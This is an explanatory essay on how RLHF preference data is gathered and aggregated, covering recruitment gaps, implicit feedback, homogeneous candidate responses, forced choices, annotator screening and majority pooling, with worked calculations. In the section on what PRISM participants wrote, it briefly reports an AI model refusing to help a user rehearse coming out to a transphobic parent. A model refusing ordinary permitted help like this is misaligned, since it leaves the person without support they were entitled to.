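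Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations, two each on anything they liked, something that mattered to them and something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100. They had no guidelines on what made an answer good, and at the end they could write what had been missing. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

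The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants and Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people put the top ten models in quite different orders.

Their most direct test of recruitment was to draw panels repeatedly from the UK and US samples, have each panel choose one model for everybody by average rating, and check how other people had rated that model. Small panels were more likely to choose badly. Panels made up of one group tended to choose models that outsiders liked less, as when American men chose for everyone else. Somewhat surprisingly, panels of 100 White Americans seemed to choose better for the US population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but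 worse for people who weren't White. No model suited everybody, and even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on offer.

PRISM reaches some people whom user feedback could not, because 16% of its participants had never knowingly used a language model. It still leaves out anyone who speaks no English or isn't on Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample leans White, Western and educated. They asked about ten demographic characteristics, but not about disability.

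HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is much larger and covers fewer countries, with judgments from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. The researchers recruited across 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or a tie on five questions, including which model was better overall. The researchers ranked the models with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties and for differences between groups, and weighted the results to match census figures.

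Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank among the 28 models, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group. InstructGPT's training dropped ties, and a developer who did that here would discard a slightly larger share of older participants' judgments.

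HUMAINE leaves out most of the world. Petrova and colleagues also list gender, education and socioeconomic status among the factors they did not use to build the sample. The top age bracket starts at 55, so a 56-year-old manager and a 90-year-old care-home resident are in the same group. Census weights can give older people on Prolific more influence, but those people are all comfortable enough with computers to do paid surveys online.

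### Why silence from users is not consent

Developers can avoid recruiting anybody by watching what users do. If someone copies a reply, she probably found it useful. It is much harder to know what to conclude when she doesn't. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as a multiplication:

copied = liked × acted

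Each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A copy is recorded only if the user liked the reply and was inclined to act on it. A zero can mean that she liked the reply but had no reason to copy it, that she disliked it but would have copied a better one, or that she disliked it and would not have copied anything.

How often users act on a reply they like, for example by copying it, depends on the kind of reply. Suppose that 70% of users like a factual answer and 70% like a message of condolence. If 60% of those who like the factual answer copy it, but only 5% of those who like the condolence message do, the copy rates will be 42% and 3.5%. A developer who treats every uncopied reply as a failure will wrongly conclude that twelve times as many users like the factual answer.

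Wang and colleagues estimate the chance that a user liked a reply she didn't copy. If p is the share of users who like the reply and t the share inclined to act, and the two are independent for that reply, the chance is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For the condolences in the example, this gives 69%, so most of the silent users were satisfied. For the factual answer, it gives 48%. But logs record only the product of p and t. A copy rate of 35% could mean that 70% of users liked the reply and half of those copied it, or that half liked it and 70% of those copied it. Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate liking and another to estimate action, and they prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. They tested it by hiding some of the labels in three existing preference datasets, using a rule they chose. Real users may stay silent for reasons that no such rule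 includes.

A lack of complaints doesn't show approval either, because a person who gives up on a system leaves no bad rating. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work of making these systems usable. Of the 385 whose answers could be classified, 52% reported cultural or language problems and 43% reported problems with connections, devices or the cost of data. Some described waiting for pages to load, retrying stalled questions, or giving up when an answer wasn't worth the data it used. Others rephrased their questions or avoided their own dialect, so their logged prompts are not the ones they would have preferred to write. The survey covered only people who use AI, and those who never started are missing from the feedback too.

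People who volunteer ratings may also differ from people who don't, although this is hard to show. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from the comparison website Arena. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and some small open models did better. PRISM paid its participants, who were more varied than Arena's visitors and talked about more controversial subjects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of volunteering.

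### How large the error can be

Survey researchers have a simple formula for the damage done by undercoverage, the absence from a sample of people who belong to the population it should describe. Let m be the missing share of the population, C the average answer among the people covered and M the average among those missing. The true average is (1 − m)C + mM. Subtracting it from C gives

error = m × (C − M)

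Suppose that 30% of a model's users are missing from the data, that 80% of the users covered approve of a response, and that only 20% of the missing users would. Measured approval is 80%, but approval among all users is 62%. The error is 0.3 × (80 − 20), or 18 percentage points.

The formula does not include the number of annotators. With 1,000 randomly chosen people from the covered group, the usual margin of error around 80% is about 2.5 points. With 100,000 it is a quarter of a point, but the estimate is still 18 points too high, and the smaller margin makes the wrong figure look more certain. If approval here means preferring response A to response B, the reward model also learns too strong a preference, with a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39 between the two scores (an 80% win rate) instead of 0.49 (62%).

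Undercoverage is harmless when few people are missing or when the missing people would have answered like everyone else. Many omissions are probably harmless for the second reason, for instance when annotators judge whether a reply followed an instruction to use two paragraphs. But we don't know how the missing people would have answered, because nobody asked them.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results held for annotators whose judgments were not in the training data. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose judgments were in the training data. A separate set of annotators, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original annotators.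 This is good evidence that the model had not learned only the tastes of a few individuals. But the extra annotators came from the same vendors, so we can't tell from this test how people whom those vendors don't reach would have judged.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, contrasts a few thousand annotators with billions of users. The contrast is slightly misleading, because a few thousand people can describe billions quite well if everyone has a chance of being chosen, but a large part of the world has no such chance.

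### Whether balancing groups would help

Even someone who accepts the formula could doubt that recruiting by demographic group would fix much, since people in the same group disagree so often. PRISM has evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues tested for statistical links between identity and choice of topic, and only 11% were significant after allowing for the type of conversation. When seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists, people still differed in which answers they preferred. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what PRISM's participants wrote about the AI they wanted. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, they call unrepresentative samples "a relatively straightforward problem" compared with the other limits of RLHF.

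The objection holds for individuals, because knowing that someone is 60 and Black barely helps a developer predict which of two replies she will choose. Almost nothing else researchers have measured predicts her choice well either. In PRISM, features of the responses such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

But the error depends on the difference between group averages, so a weak predictor can still change a result. Suppose feedback comes from 70% of a population, and 52% of them prefer response A, compared with 42% of the missing 30%. Response A wins the vote, although only 49% of the whole population prefers it. Yet group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. This small effect matters only when the vote is close or when the same bias recurs across thousands of comparisons. HUMAINE's results for age suggest that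 some group differences are larger, at least for judgments of whole conversations.

Gârbacea would avoid the problem by having models learn each user's preferences separately. This could help someone whose tastes are unusual for her group, but only once she is using the system and it has something to learn from. It would not help the people in Kenya and Nigeria who gave up because of the cost of data.

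Balancing a sample by group works best when the group is relevant to the question and when the members who join resemble those who don't. For judging a reply about grief, recruiting bereaved people probably matters more than matching the census by ethnicity. The second condition is harder to meet. A developer could quickly fill a quota of women over 55 from an online panel without reaching any widows who speak no English.

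## What annotators can choose and what they can say

Even if a developer finds the widow and pays her to compare replies, the developer may not learn what she thinks, because somebody else decided what the replies would contain, which rating options she would see and, often, what should count as a better reply.

### Replies that lean the same way

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the message "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example. In the example, some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model only writes secular replies, nobody can choose one that affirms their faith. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

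To measure how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, sorted answers by values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while people at the secular-rational end stress reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to have low trust and little tolerance of outsiders. People at the self-expression end favour environmental protection, equality for women and sexual minorities, and a say in public decisions.

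The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for story ideas or help with stage fright, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had picked the other three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one in between. About 70% of the sets of answers varied along an Inglehart-Welzel dimension, and the rest along individualism or gender roles.

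A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a choice at the opposite end scored 0, and the middle answer scored 0.5. Averaging these scores gave each participant a position on both dimensions. Participants' positions varied widely within every country. The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, perhaps because the prompts weren't political. A developer could therefore find much of this disagreement among people in the United States.

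The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each answer leaned to one side of the middle answer or the other. In English, nearly every model scored in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of the human preference scores fell in the same region. The researchers counted a person as inside it if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The 41% is a share of people's average positions, so it does not mean people would reject 59% of the models' answers.

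The figure also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. Americans picked this answer over three others 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51% and Brazilians 45%. Indian participants, half of whom read the answers in Hindi, picked it 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards self-expression, which gave that side two options out of four. When the choices are included, the scores shift towards self-expression, though many people in every country stay on the survival side and opinion remains balanced between traditional and secular-rational. The exclusion is defensible for measuring how values vary, but it makes models look less popular than they are, since many Americans evidently liked the default answer.

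The models' own answers also changed with language. In French, Italian and Portuguese they leaned the same way as in English but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

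### What a set of four contains

The result for sets of answers matters more for preference data, because annotators choose from a set. Developers usually draw each candidate answer independently. When the researchers did this, an average of only 15% of four-answer sets across the models contained at least one traditional answer, and an average of 30% contained at least one survival answer. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

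A short calculation shows why drawing more candidates is a poor remedy. If every answer has the same chance p of expressing traditional values, the chance that a set of four includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need 23 candidates per prompt for a 60% chance of including a traditional answer, and few annotators would read 23 replies about grief. The number needed is probably higher, because some prompts will hardly ever produce a traditional answer.

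Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model, in a single request, for four responses "that represent diverse values". The model writes each response after the earlier ones in the same text, so it can avoid repeating them. 60% of the sets made this way contained a traditional response and 53% contained a survival response, although the request mentioned neither.

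GPT-4o gave four independent answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and all of them began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one offered to talk through the task, another warned that chatting might be a further delay, and another pointed out that life isn't all about productivity. With this second set, people who think idleness is a fault could choose a different answer from those who think rest is a virtue.

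The researchers also tested whether the candidates affect what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, whose participants were unusually varied, and replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always picked the answer closest to a given value. The judge behaved like an annotator with one fixed and consistent preference, so only the candidates differed between the datasets. They trained models on each dataset and had the judge compare the results with the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimisation:

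| Value the judge favoured | Candidates from one model, drawn independently | PRISM's original candidates, from 21 models | Candidates from one model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, because they tended to write the same kinds of answers. Across four training methods, two models and four values, the negatively correlated set gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller Llama model towards survival values by showing it examples. Even secular-rational values were easier to learn from the more varied sets, since annotators can show a preference for those values only when they can reject an answer that expresses different ones.

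This is strong evidence that recruitment alone cannot fix the problem. A perfectly consistent traditionalist labelling the original answers to PRISM's prompts would hardly have shifted the larger model. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured it only on these two dimensions. They chose the dimensions in advance, after reading the literature and running a smaller study in which about 200 people per country could also write the replies they wanted. A value that fits neither dimension could be missing from the sets without lowering any of the percentages.

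The judge's accuracy is a further limit. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78% of the time for survival against self-expression. They argue that its mistakes cannot explain the results in the table, since the same judge labelled every dataset and graded every model. That seems right for the comparison between datasets. But a model also wrote the traditional answers, so the test doesn't show that a religious person would recognise them as her own view. A religious widow, for example, might find a model's condolences formulaic.

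Statistical correction can only partly make up for preferences missing from the data. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, deal with a similar problem in wine sales, where a preference between two wines enters the data only if the customer considered both. They divide each comparison's weight by its estimated chance of being observed, so unlikely comparisons count more. By the same logic, a comparison with a 15% chance of appearing would count about 6.7 times as much as one that was certain to appear. A comparison with no chance of appearing would never be in the data, so it could not be given more weight.

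### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one. In later rounds, all four answers were negatively correlated. Annotators explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A vendor paid the annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

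The dataset also has gaps. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff wanted to check the written explanations. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. The researchers built subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance them by education.

The choice of topics also limits what the dataset can contain. Llama wrote the shared prompts, and the researchers told it to avoid mental and emotional health, physical health, politics and human rights, among other subjects, presumably to protect annotators and avoid harmful content. A message about grief would therefore mostly get into the data when an annotator brought it up. The widow could do that, since annotators also wrote their own prompts, but ten people would not judge the same replies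 to her message.

### How far the comparison with Trouillot goes

Candidate responses can limit what annotators record, much as European observers' assumptions limited their reports of the Haitian Revolution, which Trouillot called unthinkable to them. When both responses are secular, adding annotators only adds more choices between secular responses. The finished dataset looks complete even though the candidate responses determined which preferences annotators could record.

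Trouillot's case differs from preference data in what the people involved could conceive. La Barre, the colonist who slept with his doors open, never had the idea of a successful slave revolution, so he could not have recorded it. The widow knows what she would say to a mourner. The models can write it too, since a one-sentence request made traditional answers four times as common. She lacks an opportunity to choose such an answer, which a developer can supply in an afternoon. Trouillot's case is closer to that of a researcher who draws up a list of value dimensions, because she cannot check the sets for a value that has not occurred to her.

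### The limits of a forced choice

More varied candidates won't help an annotator who thinks all of them are poor and has to choose one. Visitors to the comparison website Arena have had a "both are bad" button since April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes, all on models that stayed the same throughout, and found that 17% were for "both are bad". Without that button, about one vote in six would have counted as a win for a response the voter thought was bad.

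They describe such a vote with a simple rule. Let q(A) and q(B) be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the quality she requires. She rejects both when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

A forced choice records only which answer she thought was better, so the data don't include r. This omission matters more because people's standards change. In fourteen pairs of models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that named a winner. Comparisons are therefore steadier than verdicts on quality, which is a good reason to use them for ranking models. But forced choices from those two years would probably not have shown that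 people were becoming less satisfied.

Giving annotators another option is useful only if the developer keeps the data from those who choose it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* let annotators mark one response as slightly better, better or much better, or answer that neither was valid, and had them justify their choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each item, and the dataset excludes any item for which even one of them chose "neither". The rule is understandable, since a comparison of two useless answers may teach a model little, but it also removes cases in which annotators had the most reason to want a different answer.

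Ties are also ambiguous. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21% between closely matched models on Arena and leaves ties out of its main analysis. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties depend more on the question than on whether the models are equally good, since two models will often both succeed on an easy question or give the same answer to a factual one. An annotator may also call a tie because neither reply addresses what she cares about, and the tie button doesn't distinguish her from someone who liked both.

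### Strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers cannot tell which model people would most like to have if they know only which responses people chose, and not how strongly they preferred them. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 units and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 units.

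They prove more generally that, however many choices a dataset holds, no training method that uses only those choices is guaranteed to select the most preferred model among those it could produce. This is because the same choices are consistent with many different sets of preference strengths, which can rank the models in opposite orders. A method that uses only choices can still do well when most improvements are about equally important.

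*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that developers do recover some information about strength of preference, because a lopsided vote produces a larger Bradley-Terry gap than a close one. This works when people who care little choose almost at random, but not when everyone agrees about something trivial. If 99 annotators in 100 prefer the reply without a spelling mistake, and 99 in 100 prefer the reply without dangerous advice, the formula gives both a gap of 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets have only one judgment for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate a proportion directly.

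An alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that it took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. One annotator was willing to pay 6.34 to replace a reply that contained only an error code with a proper list of data structures, but only 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices.

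That last result is unsurprising, because the first model was trained on the kind of data used in the test. The money was also hypothetical, and five people cannot represent many points of view. Whitfill and Slocum set out to capture one developer's priorities, so they do not address how to weigh one person's strong feeling against another's. They do put the amounts on a common scale by dividing each annotator's figures by how much those figures vary. This keeps a rich annotator from counting for more than a poor one, but it also scales down the figures of someone who cares more about everything.

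### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM's participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, with no candidate responses to choose from. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned, using a list of about fifty adapted from research on human values. Truthfulness came first, with 49% of participants asking for it. Warmth and helpfulness came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each and safety at 21%.

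People who asked for truth wanted different things. Most just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness". On a disputed subject, these requests call for different answers. An annotator who trusts experts and one who distrusts them may choose different replies as the more truthful one, and the developer would see only that they disagreed.

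Some values had both supporters and opponents. Of the 229 people who brought up whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who mentioned safety rules that limit what a model will discuss, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. One participant said an AI model had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

Many wishes came with conditions. Participants wrote that a model should avoid abusive language unless a user asked for it, or should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". The question encouraged such conditions by inviting participants to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts. A choice between two replies to one message cannot express such a rule. If an annotator rejects a reply that contains swearing, the reward model cannot distinguish an objection to all swearing from an objection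 to unrequested swearing. A large dataset could in principle contain both situations and let a model learn the difference, but somebody would have to write the prompts that create them.

The percentages are rough. One researcher coded all the answers, and a second coded a tenth of them independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

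kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of answers and chance alone would give 80%, kappa is 0.5. Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.49 moderate agreement. The coders differed most over warmth, friendship and customisation, so those figures are less certain than the one for truthfulness. Agreement is difficult partly because reading people's reasons requires judgment, unlike counting clicks.

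The answers were also short, about 40 words on average, and show what came to mind first. The 51% who did not mention truthfulness surely did not want a model that lies. Religion is a more telling case. Only five people in 1,500 asked for a devout model, and only one for something the coders classed as spiritual life. Yet when Zhang and colleagues showed people traditional answers, many chose them. The two samples differ, and traditional values include more than religion, but the contrast suggests that an open question would not reliably bring out the widow's view either. She might well write "be honest and polite" if asked how an AI should behave in general, and think of prayer only when she read a reply to someone in mourning.

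What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show how a person who values truth but doesn't know the facts can train a model away from it by choosing the answer that seems better.

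### Instructions that define a better answer

Even a clear preference may not reach the data if the annotator is instructed to judge by something else. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had annotators rate each of two responses on five scales before comparing them. Those judging code also had to check whether it had enough comments and followed established style. An experienced programmer who finds comments distracting would have to mark down code she would rather use. This is a reasonable request from a company whose customers need readable code, and the resulting data describe that company's standard.

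Training may also affect how strongly people state their preferences. In the parts of the dataset that Scale AI's annotators labelled, most judgments fell near "better". In the multilingual part, where Translated supplied the annotators, they clustered around no difference. The dataset's makers suspect that Scale AI may have taught its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer verdicts. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses more similar in quality. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing from both vendors' annotators.

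*Chatbot Arena* (2024) includes instructions for an AI judge that define a helpful answer as one that responds correctly or follows the user's instructions. They also say that asking for more information about an ambiguous message is more helpful than making assumptions, so response B, which asks what happened, should beat response A. A judge that follows these instructions cannot take into account the view that asking a mourner to explain herself is intrusive.

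*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when words like "helpful" and "harmless" are left undefined, annotators with the same values may still disagree about what they mean. It recommends concrete criteria with examples, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written" instead of "high quality", and interviews to find out how annotators understand them. This should make judgments more consistent, but it also gives more influence to whoever writes the criteria. None of those three criteria would let the widow record that a reply did not comfort her.

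Community Alignment took the opposite approach and instructed annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value. This makes it more likely that a personal view will affect the choice, and the written explanations can show which standard someone used. But it excludes judgments about what other people need. A man with no religion may prefer a secular reply for himself and still think that a chatbot used by millions should sometimes mention prayer. Under these instructions he should choose the secular reply, and his opinion about other people's needs will be in the data only if he adds it to his explanation.

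## How screening and pooling remove disagreement

An annotator's clear, honest preference may have no effect on the finished model. The developer may turn her away before she starts, delete her answers as unreliable, let other annotators outvote her, or fit one score to everyone's choices. Developers take these steps mainly to remove mistakes, which are common in preference data. But they can't tell a careless answer from an unusual opinion when all they have is one click.

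### Hiring for agreement

OpenAI's screening of labelers for InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) is still one of the best-documented cases. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model responses, and OpenAI compared their answters with those of its own researchers, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both tasks. It also graded the replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. A company that needs 40 people to apply detailed instructions has good reason to screen this way, but the process also favors candidates who share the researchers' tastes.

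A hypothetical test shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 70% of candidates agree with the researchers on 85% of comparisons, while the other 30%, who like shorter and plainer replies, agree on 65%. To pass, a candidate must agree with the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. About 93% of the larger group will pass, but only 25% of the smaller group. The smaller group's share will therefore fall from 30% of the candidates to about 10% of the team, even though everyone in it answered carefully.

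Nobody has published figures on how much OpenAI's screening test changed its team's tastes. OpenAI later used unscreened annotators as a check, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as its own team did, which suggests the test had a small effect on judgments of overall quality. But that comparison averaged over many kinds of prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model still needed study on inputs where people disagree about what it should do.

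Other developers selected annotators differently. According to Lodoen and Orchard, Anthropic looked for strong writers, expecting them to judge responses better, and found that its annotators agreed 63% of the time, compared with 76% at OpenAI. The rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that a writing test admits more varied opinions. Lodoen and Orchard also mention that Menick and colleagues relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

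Some screening happens after people have done the work. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants rated chatbot replies on five scales, and about 25% of those recruited were then removed. To stay in the dataset, participants had to pass two questions that told them which option to select, spend at least five minutes on the survey, and avoid giving the same rating on all five scales. Most of these removals were probably right, but someone who had no strong view of a reply and honestly chose "neutral" on every scale could have failed the last check.

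A developer can also keep the annotators and delete the comparisons they disagreed about. NVIDIA left out items with high disagreement when it first released its 2024 dataset HelpSteer2, which then had about 10,000 pairs. The fuller version has about 12,000.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind Community Alignment), studies two datasets. One is the fuller version of HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair, and the other is MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four judgments each. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

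The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
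| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |

The samples had only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so the percentages are approximate. One typical prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Response 1 was a 356-word discussion of the considerations, and response 2 was a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and an annotator could prefer either without making a mistake.

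Much of the disagreement is therefore real but fairly minor. A person who likes paragraphs can still use a model that writes lists. Disputes about what a model should refuse to do matter more, and they were common in MultiPref but rare in the HelpSteer2 sample. Few disputes concerned values, but perhaps only because the two responses had the same outlook. Style can matter too, since some grieving users would find response A's list of ways to cope hurtful.

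### How a 70% majority becomes near certainty

Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer A to B and 30% always prefer B. The developer has many comparisons of this kind, each judged by three people drawn at random. What the reward model learns depends first on which judgments the developer keeps:

| What the developer keeps | Share of comparisons that A wins | Fitted gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
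| Every individual choice | 70% | 0.85 |
| The majority vote of three | 78% | 1.29 |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 93% | 2.54 |

As before, the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. Majority voting widens it because at least two people in a group of three will support A more often than a single person will. Keeping only unanimous pairs widens it further, since all three people in a randomly chosen group will support B in only 2.7% of cases. A developer who drops disputed pairs to get cleaner data would conclude that almost everyone prefers A.

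Now take the most favourable case, in which the developer keeps every choice and the reward model learns the correct gap of 0.85. Reinforcement learning rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from where it started. The strength of the penalty is a number that the developer sets, usually written β. If the model could give only these two responses and started out giving each half the time, training would look for the share x of A that makes the following as large as possible:

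x·r(A) + (1 − x)·r(B) − β[x ln(x/0.5) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.5)]

The first two terms are the average reward. The part in square brackets measures the distance from the starting model and is zero when x is one half. At the maximum, a slightly larger x gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty, which gives

ln(x / (1 − x)) = (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The gap on the right is ln(7/3), so the odds of A over B in the trained model are (7/3)^(1/β). They rise steeply as the penalty gets weaker:

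| β | Odds of A over B | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the model gives each response as often as annotators preferred it. At β = 0.1, a common setting for direct preference optimisation, which has the same optimum, the model almost never gives B. The reward model recorded the 70:30 split correctly, but training turned it into near certainty by pushing the model towards whichever response scores higher. Even a model that began by giving B 99% of the time would end up choosing A by about 48 to 1 at β = 0.1.

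Real training is more complicated because a language model can write a vast number of responses, developers often stop before reaching the optimum, and scores learned on one prompt affect scores on others. But the effect should go in the same direction whenever the penalty is weak.

It is less obvious whether this result is bad. If a model cannot tell which users prefer B, always giving A will suit 70% of them, while mixing the responses 70:30 would suit only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). For a single message, the majority's choice is a sensible default. The objection is stronger when the same people are in the minority on one prompt after another, because they never get the response they prefer. A pooled score also doesn't show that 30% of the annotators wanted B, so it gives the developer no reason to look for something better, such as a reply that asks users what they want.

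Trained reward models do behave this way. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pooled HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores and tested it on pairs it had not seen. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators had agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they had agreed on a tie. The average difference was 1.22 across diverging pairs and 1.34 where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, so the model separated the responses more when the disagreement was sharpest. Training on all the individual judgments did not solve the problem.

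The researchers had more success with a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. Given one disputed pair and one that people agreed on, this model was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to identify the disputed one. Developers can use it to find where a single answer will disappoint people, though it doesn't settle what a chatbot should say. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner where humans are split, which can penalise a model for asking what the user meant, as response B does.

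### When there are more than two responses

With two responses, fitting one reward model amounts to majority rule. With three or more, the model follows a different voting method, the Borda count, which ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its opponents. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) proves this for a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to people with different preferences.

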